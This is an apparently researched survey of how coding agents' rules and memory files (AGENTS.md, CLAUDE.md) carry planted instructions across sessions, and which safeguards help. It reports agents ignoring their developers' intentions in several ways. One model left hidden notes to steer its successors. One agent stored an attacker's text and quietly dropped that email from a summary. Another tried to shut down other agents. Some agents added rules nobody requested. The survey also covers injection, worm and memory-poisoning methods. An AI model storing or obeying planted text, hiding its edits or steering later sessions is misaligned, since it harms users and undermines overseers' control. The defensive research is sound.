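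Li and colleagues also tried 30 attacks that asked for something harmful in the same session. These worked on Codex in 23.3% of cases, far less often than the attempts to change AGENTS.md. One possible explanation is that a model that would refuse to send out a password might still add a line to a file, but the two sets of cases also differ in other ways.

### Why the two studies disagree

The main reason is probably that Li and colleagues kept only attacks that had already worked. They had a model generate the cases, then tested them on a trial agent, OpenClaw running DeepSeek V4 Pro. Only 20.1% of the generated writing cases passed this screening. The table therefore shows how often attacks that worked on the trial agent also work on another agent, whereas Gadgil and colleagues report the results of a first round of attempts.

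A rough calculation suggests that the two results are compatible. If every case that failed the screening would also have failed on the coding agents, the success rates across all the generated cases would be

$$0.201 \times 0.767 \approx 15\% \quad\text{for Codex and}\quad 0.201 \times 0.433 \approx 9\% \quad\text{for Claude Code.}$$

The true rates could be higher, because some of the rejected cases might have worked on these agents. The 20.1% also covers attacks on files other than AGENTS.md, and some cases failed because they were badly constructed. Still, at rates near 10%, researchers trying a few attacks by hand would mostly see failures.

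An attacker can screen attacks in the same way. Generating them cost Li and colleagues no more than $0.10 per success. But attacks that passed the screening didn't always work again. OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the combination used for screening, wrote the planted text in 86.7% of the AGENTS.md cases when it repeated them.

The studies also had no models in common. Gadgil and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Their failure to get text into the files would be more surprising if they tried it in the workspace from their main experiment, because its instructions told agents to write down anything useful without asking permission.

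### Pasted text, unseen writes and stored links

A third study, *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026), found that agents often save planted instructions, and that how the text reaches them matters. The researchers gave Claude Code and OpenClaw quiz questions with a planted passage in the middle, worded like a user's request to remember a rule for later office work, such as adding an outsider to calendar events. Claude Code stored the rule in persistent memory in 66.9% of trials and OpenClaw in 73.7%. Both products ran DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the result for Claude Code doesn't show how Anthropic's own models would behave.

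Claude Code stored the rule in 91.4% of trials when the material was plain text, 61.9% when it was a PDF and 47.5% when it was an image. Huang and colleagues suggest that plain text goes straight into the task, while the agent needs a tool to open a PDF or an image and is then more likely to treat the content as untrusted. This fits the instruction hierarchy, which ranks tool output below user messages. If a developer pastes a stranger's text into a request, the agent may therefore give it the same authority as the developer's own words.

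In later sessions, the stored rule led Claude Code to leak private information in 81.7% of trials, and OpenClaw in 55.5%. The gap between sessions was largest for Claude Code with Qwen3-Max, which leaked in 6.4% of trials in the first session and 70.0% later. This comparison exaggerates the effect of storing the rule, because the later tasks matched the rule's condition, while the quiz questions in the first session gave the agent no reason to use a calendar.

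The user may not notice when an agent writes a planted instruction into its own files. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) describes a run in which a user asked an OpenClaw assistant running GPT-5.4 to summarise four unread emails, one of which came from an attacker posing as the user. The assistant wrote the attacker's text into its permanent user profile and left that email out of the summary. The user saw only the chat, which didn't show changes to files.

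The harmful text can be in a document that the file links to. Shapira and colleagues describe how a researcher who wasn't an agent's owner persuaded it to co-write a "constitution" for a chat server. The agent saved a link to the document, which the researcher could still edit, in its memory file. The researcher later added "holidays" with special rules, and the agent followed them. On one of these holidays, it tried to make other agents shut down. Anyone who checked the memory file would have seen the link but no harmful instruction.

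An attacker can also change an agent's memory files without going through the agent. Gadgil and colleagues cite a Cisco demonstration in which a malicious npm package did this to Claude Code, a method Anthropic blocked in version 2.1.50. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes similar tests on personal assistants, where a section added to the memory file has the same effect as one the agent wrote.

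### What planted lines did over several sessions

For their main experiment, Gadgil and colleagues built a workspace for a fictional software engineer, with a small code project and notes on coding preferences and personal finances. They tested Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 in Codex. In each trial, they planted an instruction with one of three goals.

- **Exposing a key:** every new Python file must include code that prints the user's private SSH key, a secret used to log in to other computers. The text presented this as part of a licence audit and was in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which load automatically.
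- **Installing a flawed package:** the agent must install an old version of a library with known security flaws. This was in a file of coding preferences, which the agent reads only if it decides to.
- **Promoting a product:** the agent must recommend an American Express card whenever the user asks about money. This was in a file of general behaviour rules, which the agent also has to open itself.

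Because each goal had its own file, the experiment can't separate the effect of the request from the effect of its location.

The researchers first ran single sessions, then sequences of three in which files carried over between sessions. In the first session, the agent got a task on which it could follow the planted instruction, such as adding a route-finding algorithm. The second was an unrelated request for a summary, and the third was another test like the first. The researchers ran ten trials for each combination.

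The table shows the sequences in which both tests used the same planted instruction. "Obeyed" gives the attack success rate for the first and then the second test, which is the share of trials in which the agent followed the instruction. "Kept" gives the persistence rate, which is the share of trials in which the instruction was still in the memory files at the end.

| Model | Key: obeyed | Key: kept | Package: obeyed | Package: kept | Card: obeyed | Card: kept |
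|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 60%, 100% | 100% | 80%, 10% | 100% | 10%, 0% | 60% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0%, 0% | 100% | 70%, 90% | 100% | 0%, 0% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30%, 0% | 0% | 0%, 0% | 100% | 40%, 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0%, 0% | 20% | 80%, 10% | 100% | 100%, 90% | 100% |

#### Why Haiku obeyed more often the second time

Haiku exposed the key in six of the first tests and in all ten of the second. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the increase to the code from the first test. The project already had a file that printed the key when Haiku wrote another algorithm, so the request looked like an established convention.

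The explanation is plausible, but the rise rests on four trials. If nothing had changed between the tests, the chance that all four refusals would fall in the first one is

$$\binom{10}{4} \Big/ \binom{20}{4} = \frac{210}{4845} \approx 4.3\%.$$

This treats the sessions as independent, which they weren't, and it singles out the most striking of twelve comparisons. Haiku also obeyed the same instruction in 80% of the single-session trials, under the same conditions as the first test here, so the rate can shift by 20 points by chance.

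If the explanation is right, deleting the line from CLAUDE.md may not end the attack, because the code still contains an example for the agent to copy. The researchers did not test removing the line while leaving the code in place.

#### Why a lower success rate can be misleading

Haiku and GPT-5.5 installed the flawed package in 80% of first tests but only 10% of second ones. According to Gadgil and colleagues, the rate fell because the package was already on the computer, not because the models had become more careful. Haiku skipped the install as unnecessary, and GPT-5.5 behaved similarly. Opus often ran the install command anyway, so its rate rose.

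GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but it didn't treat the instruction as suspicious either. In one example, it moved the requirement from the preferences file into AGENTS.md and told the user to install the package. An agent might never open the preferences file, but the requirement would now load in every session that used that AGENTS.md. GPT-5.2 had also reworded it as a short note about testing, so a search for the original text could miss it. The attack success rate for these trials is 0%, although the planted instruction had gained authority.

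*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways planted text can survive. The original entry can stay in memory (persistence), or later sessions can write the text into new entries or add it to harmless existing ones (propagation). The benchmark covers memory systems, which store and retrieve notes for an agent, but the distinction also fits rules files. GPT-5.2's new line in AGENTS.md and Haiku's key-printing code are both examples of propagation. Gadgil and colleagues' persistence rate doesn't count the code, which is outside the memory files.

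#### Refusing a line without removing it

Opus never exposed the key, but the instruction was still in CLAUDE.md at the end of every sequence. Opus also refused to promote the card and told the user that the rule looked like a prompt injection. It recommended deleting the lines and asked whether it should. Nobody answered, so the rule stayed in nine of ten trials.

For a planted instruction to cause harm later, the text has to remain and the next agent has to obey it:

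$$P(\text{later harm}) = P(\text{text remains}) \times P(\text{next agent obeys} \mid \text{text remains}).$$

Neither term includes the attack success rate of the model that opened the file first. If Opus leaves the key instruction in place every time and the developer's next session runs Haiku, which obeyed it in 60–80% of first tests, the risk in that session is also about 60–80%. Developers have ordinary reasons to switch, such as moving to a cheaper model when they are close to a usage limit. Gadgil and colleagues didn't test switching models between sessions, so the 60–80% estimate combines results from separate trials.

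Asking before deleting is still a reasonable policy. A developer who reads Opus's warning can remove the line in seconds, and an agent that deletes whatever looks suspicious might also remove a legitimate rule. The 90% persistence rate applies when no one responds, as in a scheduled run.

#### Deleting the line and writing a new one

Other models edited the file without asking. GPT-5.2 had removed the key instruction by the end of all ten sequences, and GPT-5.5 had removed it by the end of eight. Both replaced it with a security rule of their own. Haiku removed the card rule in four sequences and GPT-5.2 in five. GPT-5.2 replaced it with a rule against recommending brands unless the user asks about that kind of product.

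GPT-5.2 exposed the key in three of the first tests before the instruction disappeared. Gadgil and colleagues don't report whether the code it wrote in those tests stayed in the project.

The replacement rules can also cause problems. GPT-5.2's security rule forbids any "telemetry" code that makes outbound network requests. (Telemetry is data a program sends back about its own use.) If the team later wants ordinary usage statistics, an agent may refuse to add them because of a rule no developer requested. The rule generalises from one malicious instruction, just as the invented rule about mocks did from one mistake in a checkout test.

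The card rule was also easier to catch because another instruction file in the workspace required the agent to stay neutral about brands. Opus and Haiku both cited that conflict, but GPT-5.5 still recommended the card in nearly every trial. Without such a conflict, a planted recommendation can look like a preference the user once expressed.

Instructions that look harmless can also lead to harm, so looking for signs of an attacker would miss some dangerous ones. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *CONTRA*, searched for configuration files that contained no manipulative text but would lead a personal assistant to do something harmful, such as raising a speaker's volume to an unsafe level. They found at least one for 39.2% of 1,590 harmful actions. Each search could try up to 125 configurations, so most of the configurations tried may have been safe.

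#### Two different planted lines

Gadgil and colleagues also ran sequences in which the two tests used different planted instructions. When the package instruction came first, Opus obeyed it in 70% or 80% of trials and GPT-5.5 in 40% or 50%, depending on which test followed. When it came after the key instruction, neither model ever obeyed it. The researchers suggest that the blatant key instruction made the models more suspicious of the subtler package instruction.

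Since each session starts with an empty context, suspicion can carry over only through the files. The key instruction was still in Opus's CLAUDE.md at the end of each of these sequences, so Opus probably received both planted texts in the last session. The obvious one may have made it suspicious of the other. GPT-5.5 had usually deleted at least one of the two by the end, but its own security rule may have made it similarly suspicious. Haiku, by contrast, installed the package in all ten trials after the key test.

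Across these mixed sequences, Opus had the lowest average attack success rate (18.3%) and the highest persistence rate (93.3%). GPT-5.2 had a similar success rate (22.5%) but a persistence rate of 23.3%. Here, a trial counted as persistent only if both planted instructions survived, which makes the persistence rates lower than they would be for a single instruction.

### How far these results extend

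With ten trials per combination, one trial changes a rate by ten percentage points. Differences of 20 or 30 points may therefore be due to chance, but contrasts such as Opus keeping the key instruction every time and GPT-5.2 never keeping it are too big to be.

The workspace's behaviour file also encouraged agents to edit their own instructions. It described self-modification as "expected behavior, not extraordinary" and told agents never to ask before a routine update. This probably made deletion, relocation and new safety rules more common than in a project whose CLAUDE.md has no such rule. Opus still asked before deleting the card rule.

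Newer models have replaced the four that Gadgil and colleagues tested. Santos de Moura and colleagues used a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, but they put the project in a fresh folder for each task, so their experiment can't show whether that model leaves a planted file in place.

### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

An attacker can also include a request that the agent pass the planted instruction on to other agents. If the next agent saves the text in its own files and passes it on too, the instruction spreads without further help from the attacker. In *AgentWorm* (first circulated as *ClawWorm*), Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this with OpenClaw assistants that exchanged messages on an isolated network.

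Across 2,250 trials with five models, 63% of attacks completed the full cycle, in which an assistant saved the text, acted on it after a restart and passed it on. About 23% failed at the first step because the planted text never got into AGENTS.md. The writing step therefore succeeded often, but the attacking agent could make three attempts, each with up to eight conversational turns, whereas a web page cannot reply to the assistant.

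In a separate *AgentWorm* test, the text stayed in AGENTS.md through five restarts in all 90 trials, which shows that loading a file repeatedly doesn't make an agent clean it up. But a restart gives an agent little reason to review its file, and some models did delete planted lines in Gadgil and colleagues' longer tasks.

Here too, assistants did not always act on the text they saved. Kimi K2.5 saved it in 65% of trials but carried out the harmful command in only 48%, often because it blocked the command after the restart. An assistant that blocks the command can still pass the text to others.

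The spread also depended on how assistants passed on the text. When they shared a web link or an installable skill, the next assistant received an exact copy. When a model had to retype the instruction, the wording became vaguer and less commanding with each step. With chains capped at five steps, retyped instructions averaged 3.0 steps, compared with 4.8 for skills.

*AgentWorm* estimates how fast an outbreak could grow by multiplying the number of other assistants each one contacts per round by the success rate. With five contacts, this gives $5 \times 0.40 = 2.0$ new infections per round for the most resistant model and $5 \times 0.84 = 4.2$ for the least. An outbreak grows if assistants pass the text on faster than people remove it. *AgentWorm* assumes both the five contacts and the removal rate, which it sets at 5% of infected assistants per round. Even if half of them were cleaned up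 each round, it projects that between 37% and 58% of assistants would be infected in the long run, depending on the model.

An agent can pass text on without being told to, as one did when it shared the link to the editable constitution with another agent and explained what the document was for. In a different test by Shapira and colleagues, an agent decoded a disguised message meant to spread, identified its purpose, and refused to broadcast it.

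Coding agents usually work in separate projects and seldom message one another, so this kind of spread has fewer opportunities. But text can still pass between them through rules files. If an agent adds a line to a shared AGENTS.md and someone merges the change, every colleague's agent will load it. DataHub's AGENTS.md already includes an instruction, for a harmless reason, to copy the file into each new dataset's folder, and every copy would include any line planted in the original.

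## What does a test of a single fresh session miss?

A typical test gives an agent one task in a clean project and then discards the result. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) reports that even evaluations of agents with memory mostly score each session without regard to earlier ones. A fresh start makes a test easy to repeat, but it leaves out whatever earlier sessions would have added to the agent's files.

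What an agent does depends on the model, the request and the text of those files. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, expresses this in two equations. In a simplified form, $F_t$ is the text of the files at the start of session $t$, $u_t$ is the request and $a_t$ is what the agent does:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid u_t, F_t), \qquad F_{t+1} = M(F_t, u_t, a_t, e_t).$$

The first equation gives the probability of each action for a given request and set of files. The second gives the files for the next session, where $e_t$ stands for outside influences such as a colleague's edit. A test that always starts from the same file estimates the probabilities in the first equation for that file only. Running it a thousand times makes the estimate more precise, but doesn't measure how the agent acts with other files or which files its own sessions would produce.

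In the invented example of the online shop, a test with an empty CLAUDE.md would have missed the rule about mocks, which did no harm until session 9.

A test can also miss a harmful line that is already in memory. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 stored a planted instruction to leak data. They leaked data when a later request was to send something, but not when it was only to draft it. Two tests of the same model with the same memory would therefore have given opposite results.

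### What studies of rules files leave out

Studies of rules files have the same gap, usually for good reasons. Xu and Wu switched off Claude Code's auto memory and started every run from a fresh copy of the project. They don't explain why they switched memory off, but they ran each project twice per condition, and with memory on, a note saved in the first run could have influenced the second.

These results describe only the first feature an agent adds after a file goes out of date. When Claude Code followed the outdated line about `print`, an instruction to follow the existing code became ambiguous for the next agent. When Codex CLI rewrote the old modules to match the file, the next session would find no conflict between the file and the code. We can't predict what would happen next in either case from the finding that 91.4% of choices followed the code.

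Santos de Moura and colleagues took tasks from real projects but removed the projects' history and existing instruction files. They put each project in a new folder with a single commit that already contained the planted file, so only that file differed between conditions. Removing the history probably also kept agents from looking up the code that the benchmark had cut out.

This set-up favours the attacker in a single session but may disadvantage the attacker over several. A later session could copy code that lacks safety checks, but this experiment had no later sessions.

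Gadgil and colleagues carried files over between sessions, and *MemHarmBench* (2026) tests the agent in a new session after the one in which it read the planted text. These short sequences can show whether a line survives, but not how months of ordinary work change a file.

### What changes as memory builds up

Some results change between sessions, including how often agents obeyed the planted lines in Gadgil and colleagues' trials. But those lines were attacks, so the trials don't show whether harmless notes can also change an agent's behaviour.

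Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested that in *Remembering More, Risking More*, and began by showing how a long-running test can mislead. They ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from one Enron employee's mailbox, from the period before the company collapsed. Violations such as leaks of private information accumulated over time, even for an assistant without memory, because the emails themselves had become more sensitive.

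The researchers therefore used the same 40 test requests throughout. They built up an assistant's memory from a series of ordinary interactions, froze a copy after every 200 interactions and tested each copy with the 40 requests, which they kept out of the memory. They attributed a violation to memory only if an assistant without memory answered the same request safely and they could trace the unsafe content to something stored.

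Across eight memory system designs, such violations generally became more common as more was stored. On invented records from a medical practice and a university registrar, the rate reached 30–50% for some designs but stayed at around 10–20% for one that favoured recent exchanges. These rates don't show how common violations are in ordinary use, because the researchers chose requests that had caused trouble in a pilot run.

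Their second experiment is closer to rules files. It used OpenClaw and a similar product, SecLaw, which both store memory in plain Markdown. In each of 20 tests, the memory contained a note by the agent on how to do a routine job, such as checking that a service is working. Following the note carelessly would expose a password or key. The researchers also added as many as 20,000 tokens of harmless notes about other development work.

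As the memory grew, agents exposed the secrets more often in all seven combinations of model and product tested. The exposure rate rose most for Claude Haiku 4.5 and least for Claude Opus 4.6. For GPT-5.4, it levelled off at 10% in OpenClaw but reached 30% in SecLaw, so the result depended on the software as well as the model. No agent pointed out the unsafe step.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that a longer memory draws attention away from safety instructions, and that routine notes about configurations make handling secrets look normal. Their filler made the memory longer and consisted of such notes, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. McMillan found no clear effect of file length, which slightly favours the second. The researchers also added the filler themselves, so the experiment shows what a longer memory does, but not whether an agent's own sessions would produce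 a similar memory.

An older study, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), let the coding agent SE-Agent build up memory while using the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent's refusals of harmful requests then fell by 45%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A test with an empty memory would have measured only the 0.6% rate. The study also found that particular incidents in an agent's experience can cause such a change, so the number of sessions may matter less than what happened in them.

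Developers' own audits can also miss behaviour that a single session doesn't reveal. In a 2026 exercise, Anthropic deliberately trained a model to misbehave only after several sessions with the same memory file. An audit missed the behaviour, although the company's monitoring caught it. The exercise isn't evidence that models develop such behaviour on their own.

### Could a tester simply read the files?

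The first of two good objections to all this is that rules files are plain text. Anyone with access to a project can open AGENTS.md, compare it with last month's version and restore the old one, whereas nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Gadgil and colleagues similarly describe files that users curate as transparent and version-controlled.

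A tester also doesn't need to wait months for files to accumulate, because real ones already exist. An evaluator could take several hundred rules files from public projects and run one session with each. This would cover far more of the situations an agent encounters than testing with an empty file, and would be an easy improvement to most existing tests.

But people and older models wrote those files. Testing with them can show how a new model behaves on its first day in an existing project, but not how it behaves after editing the instructions itself for three months. Running one session per file also can't show whether the model would eventually remove a bad line or copy it elsewhere.

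Reading the files helps only if someone does it and can judge what the text will do. Reviewers raise no concern about most changes to rules files, colleagues don't see a developer's auto memory, and some text doesn't appear on the screen. Even a careful reader may not predict the effect. In the experiment with OpenClaw and SecLaw, a reviewer would have had no reason to delete any of the added notes, because each was harmless on its own.

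Restoring an old version may not undo the effect either. Tallam gave GPT-4.1 mini a description of itself as careful, then replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive answers. Under the second description, the agent built up memories of users who preferred speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the first description but kept the memories. Another model scored how quick and decisive the agent's answers to five tasks were.

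| Self-description | Memories | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | None | 2.0 |
| Decisive | None | 7.0 |
| Decisive | Kept | 7.0 |
| Careful, restored | Kept | 5.4 |

About two thirds of the change therefore remained:

$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68.$$

The memories made no difference to this score until Tallam removed the decisive description.

The experiment is very small and has no condition where the agent collects the same memories under the careful description. Because the users had asked for speed, the agent may simply have been respecting their wishes. The experiment does show that restoring one file isn't a full reset when the agent also keeps notes elsewhere.

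A program can do some of the reading. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a program that checked the request and the retrieved memories before an office assistant replied. It caught 97% of violations in the medical practice and 98% at the registrar. But its overall accuracy scores imply that only about 54% of its warnings in the medical practice and about 40% at the registrar were correct. They did not report how it performed on agents that keep their memory in Markdown files.

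### Do models leave notes to steer their successors?

The notes discussed so far came from an attacker, a researcher or an agent doing its job. An agent might also write a note so that later sessions pursue an aim its user doesn't share. The best-known report of this is in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model and its safety tests.

For the system card, the outside evaluator Apollo Research tested an early version of the model, saved before training was complete. Apollo saw it make several attempts to undermine its developers' intentions, including "leaving hidden notes to future instances of itself". Apollo said the attempts would probably not have worked in practice.

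The tests were contrived. Most told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used the kind of instructions a normal assistant receives. Anthropic attributes much of the behaviour to the snapshot's tendency to obey harmful system prompts too readily. It reduced this tendency before release and believed the final model behaved much like other released models in such situations, though it had no results for that model on Apollo's tests.

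Apollo Research later ran these tests on the released version. *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reports that both the snapshot and the released version regularly left notes for a successor. When the scenario gave the model no goal, or gave it a goal without telling it to put that goal above everything else, the released version's overall rate of deceptive or subversive behaviour was about half the snapshot's. When the scenario did tell the model to put its goal above everything else, the rates didn't differ significantly.

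In one example, the model worked for a fictional social network that planned to replace it with a system focused on engagement. It checked that a copy of itself had taken the replacement's place, then left that copy a file recommending strict moderation of comments. The file had an ordinary name and read like a policy memo, so it was not hidden in the sense the system card describes. Apollo Research doesn't consider this case worrying in itself, but sees it as evidence that models increasingly understand that they lack lasting memory and can leave notes. It also warns that the tests don't separate what a model can do from what it tends to do.

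A note can steer a later session only if the model in that session also follows it. Anthropic tested this with a fictional scenario in which Opus 4 had already copied itself out of the company's control. The system prompt told the model to continue and pointed it to notes supposedly written by an earlier instance. The model generally carried on without questioning the task, and Anthropic says this behaviour was still largely present in the released version. But a model had invented the notes for the test, and because the system prompt also told Opus 4 to continue, the result doesn't show how much the notes alone would have influenced it.

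None of these examples comes from ordinary use. Anthropic's wider assessment of Opus 4, which included real use by staff and outside testers, found no evidence of hidden dangerous goals in any version it studied. More recent evidence also comes largely from artificial settings. Anthropic (2026) reported simulations with 14 models from six developers in which researchers looked for misbehaviour. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low, citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations rather than notes to successors.

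The two-week trial by Shapira and colleagues is closer to ordinary use, because people dealt with continuously running agents that could rewrite their own instructions. The agents could also plan their own work by adding tasks to a checklist that the software ran every 30 minutes, but they rarely did. They usually asked their owners for detailed directions, even when told to act independently. Faults in the scheduling software may partly explain this, but even after these were fixed, the researchers saw no such planning unless a person explicitly asked for it.

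The trial is some evidence that agents don't readily use their files to pursue their own plans. But it was short, used models that newer ones have since replaced, and had no comparison group with fixed instructions.

Unwanted steering is also hard to recognise from a note's text, because every useful note steers later sessions, as auto memory is meant to do. "Don't ask before running the tests" could be a developer's preference, an overgeneralisation from one remark or a way for the agent to avoid supervision. A reader can usually tell these apart only by checking what the developer asked for in the session that produced the note.

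### A test over many sessions

None of these studies follows coding agents through months of real edits while comparing them with agents whose files are reset. A study that did could combine existing methods. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) carries an assistant's memory and mistakes from each session into the next without repairing them. This is realistic, but a failure in session 30 could have started in any earlier session. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' frozen copies make the cause easier to find.

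A combined test could work as follows.

1. The researchers choose ten open-source projects with their full history and existing rules files. For each, they select 100 tasks from later in that history.
2. An agent does the tasks in order, one per session, with auto memory on. Its code stays in the project, and the maintainers' real edits to the rules file arrive on schedule.
3. A second copy of the agent does the same tasks. Before each session, the software clears its auto memory and restores the rules file to the maintainers' latest version.
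4. After every ten sessions, the researchers give both agents the same 20 probe tasks on a copy of the project, which they then discard. They run each probe once with the accumulated files and once with none.

The reset in step 3 uses the maintainers' latest version because a file frozen at the start would go out of date, and the test would then partly measure the effects of outdated instructions. The probes run at fixed intervals because agents that edit often would dominate the results if researchers tested only after an edit. *MicroVerse* (2026), a simulation in which agents can revise a profile of their own values and goals, records the profiles at regular intervals for this reason.

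The probes should include different kinds of request, because a stored line may have no effect until a particular kind of request triggers it. In some runs, the researchers could also switch models halfway through, as developers do.

The test would need 2,000 working sessions and 8,000 probes. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 short replays cost $3.55. At that rate, 10,000 sessions would cost about $1,200. Longer tasks could easily cost ten times as much, but a research group can still afford that.

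Ten projects are few, and sessions within a project aren't independent. If accumulated files made no difference, the chance of the same agent doing worse in at least nine of the ten would be

$$2 \times \frac{10 + 1}{2^{10}} \approx 2.1\%.$$

For eight of ten, it would be 10.9%, so only a fairly consistent effect would be detectable. Detecting a less consistent one would require more projects.

Reviewers could also check the same sessions for attempts to steer later ones, by comparing each line with what the user had asked for, without knowing which agent wrote it. If they found no attempts in 2,000 working sessions, the true rate would probably be below $3/2000 = 0.15\%$, assuming the sessions are independent. That would still allow up to 1,500 attempts in a million sessions.

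## Which safeguards work, and against what?

Most safeguards for rules files address only one kind of failure. A scanner for invisible characters doesn't detect outdated rules, and even a careful reviewer can't see text that is hidden on screen.

| Failure | Main safeguards | Evidence | What gets past them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible text | A scanner, or software that removes the characters | A program can match known characters exactly, but nearly all alarms are false | Visible text, HTML comments, files that nobody scans |
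| Visible malicious text | A required human reviewer; limits on what the agent can do | One small experiment supports strict limits; the case for reviewers is indirect | Bad advice about code; harmful actions that the task's permissions cover |
| A wrong rule that the agent wrote in good faith | Approval before the agent edits the file | No direct measurement | A sensible-looking rule that is too broad |
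| An outdated rule | Checks of paths and commands; a sentence stating that the code takes precedence | The sentence worked well in small test projects | Outdated conventions that no checker recognises |
| A rule nobody can explain | Recorded reasons; a trial without the rule | Mixed | Problems that occur rarely |

### Scanning for invisible characters

A scanner checks each character's code point against a list, so it finds every listed character, but it can't determine whether that character belongs in the file. In Nakibly and Babo's search of READMEs, nearly every alarm was false, but fewer than one file in 1,000 raised one. If rules files are similar, a team could have someone review every flagged change before accepting it and would rarely be delayed.

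Teams that write in Persian, Arabic or Hebrew, or that use combined emoji, would get more alarms. They can reduce the number by setting separate rules for each type of character. Tag characters have little ordinary use outside the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, where they follow a black flag emoji, so a scanner can reject them anywhere else. It can allow a single zero-width joiner between two emoji but flag a long run of zero-width characters between English words. Direction controls are suspicious in an all-English file, but in a file with Hebrew text, someone who knows the language has to check them. Deleting all these characters automatically would be simpler, but it would misspell Persian words and split emoji.

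Unlike GitHub's warning, a check before each merge also protects people who work from the command line. But it misses auto memory and stray files such as the one in the Downloads folder, and only the agent software could scan everything it loads.

Harmful instructions in ordinary wording are much harder to scan for. Santos de Moura and colleagues expect a keyword filter to miss their harmful rules files. Agents can't replace a filter, since *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that they explicitly recognised a malicious skill file as a threat in only 1.99% of runs. The study recommends scanning each skill file and its scripts before the agent loads them, but a scanner that relies on a model may have the same weaknesses as AI reviewers.

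### Human owners and separate pull requests

On GitHub, a file named CODEOWNERS assigns parts of a project to people or teams. If the project also turns on the matching branch rule, nobody can merge a change to those parts through a pull request without an owner's approval. A team can list its rules files there, along with any files those rules import and CODEOWNERS itself.

The branch rule matters because agents can often push changes themselves. Claude Code now normally starts in auto mode, in which a second model, instead of the developer, reviews many of the agent's actions. According to Anthropic, this mode allows pushes to any ordinary branch of the current repository, including the main one, though GitHub's branch protection still applies.

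Changes to rules files should also get their own pull request, because a reviewer can easily overlook them among other files. Copilot's code reviewer loads AGENTS.md and, according to GitHub, now CLAUDE.md from the proposed branch, so a new rule submitted with code can influence the review of that code. In a separate pull request, the rule can affect only its own review.

The evidence that owners help is indirect. Human reviewers catch invented facts and pointless rules that AI reviewers miss, so an owner who knows the project is well placed to find them. But required approval doesn't guarantee that anyone read the change, and nobody has measured whether projects with owners have better rules files.

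GitHub is stricter with Agentic Workflows, its service for running agents automatically. It gives these agents read-only access by default and limits their changes to types of output that the project has declared. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the service also refuses any patch that touches an instruction file, unless the project changes that setting. A project can, for example, have the service open an issue instead, so that a person decides. In June, the protected files depended on the agent: AGENTS.md for Copilot and Codex, and CLAUDE.md and the `.claude` folder for Claude. Claude Code has since started loading AGENTS.md, so projects that run it in Agentic Workflows should check that both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md are protected.

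Checksums can show that an instruction file has changed since its checksum was recorded. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* describes an installer that computes a checksum for each instruction file and stops if it doesn't match the recorded one. A record in the project, stamped using a key, also reveals accidental edits. But a malicious program running under the developer's account can read the key and forge the stamp, so the stamp would not have stopped a compromised library like the one in NVIDIA's test.

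### Asking before the agent writes

An owner sees a new rule only after the agent has written it, and never sees auto memory. If a prompt appears when the agent writes a rule, the developer who made the correction sees it while they still remember the reason. In the invented online shop example, the developer could have changed "Never call external services in tests" to a rule about live payments before anyone else's agent loaded it.

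None of the four main products clearly provides this prompt by default. The table gives the defaults for ordinary interactive sessions.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor | Copilot in VS Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the documentation | November 2026 | May 2026 | September 2026 | August to December 2026 |
| Edits to a rules file in the top folder | No prompt | No prompt | No prompt, unless it counts as a configuration file | No rules file on the list that requires approval |
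| Commands | A second model reviews most of them | Run in a sandbox; prompt for network access | Approval needed | Common read-only ones run; risky ones need approval |
| Unfamiliar folders | Hooks in project settings depend on trust | May be read-only until the user trusts the folder | No trust prompt | Workspace Trust |

Claude Code's second model reviews edits in the working folder only if they touch a protected path. The protected paths include the `.claude` folder but not a CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md in the top folder, so an agent can rewrite the project's main instructions without any check. A team can get some protection by keeping the file at `.claude/CLAUDE.md`, which Claude Code also loads. To require a person's approval, the team can add an "ask" rule for edits to the file, which forces a prompt even in auto mode. Auto memory notes are exempt from this protection, presumably because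 a prompt for each one would defeat their purpose.

Codex makes `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` read-only inside a project, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, but the list doesn't include AGENTS.md. The developer's personal AGENTS.md is better protected because it is outside the project, where edits need approval.

According to Cursor's *Agent Security*, configuration files such as workspace settings are exempt from automatic editing. Cursor also protects `.vscode`, `.cursorignore` and some of its own configuration. The default for approving commands is less clear. In June, Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of documentation changes, recorded that Auto-review had become the default. In this mode, a classifier takes over some approvals. The September page, however, describes manual approval, so developers should check which mode their copy uses.

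Copilot in VS Code loads both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md by default, and Microsoft's *AI settings reference* shows an empty list of files that need approval before an edit. A team can add both files to that list to require approval for edits to them. This protection is partial, because commands and other tools can still change the files, and automatic approval modes can skip the check, as Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns.

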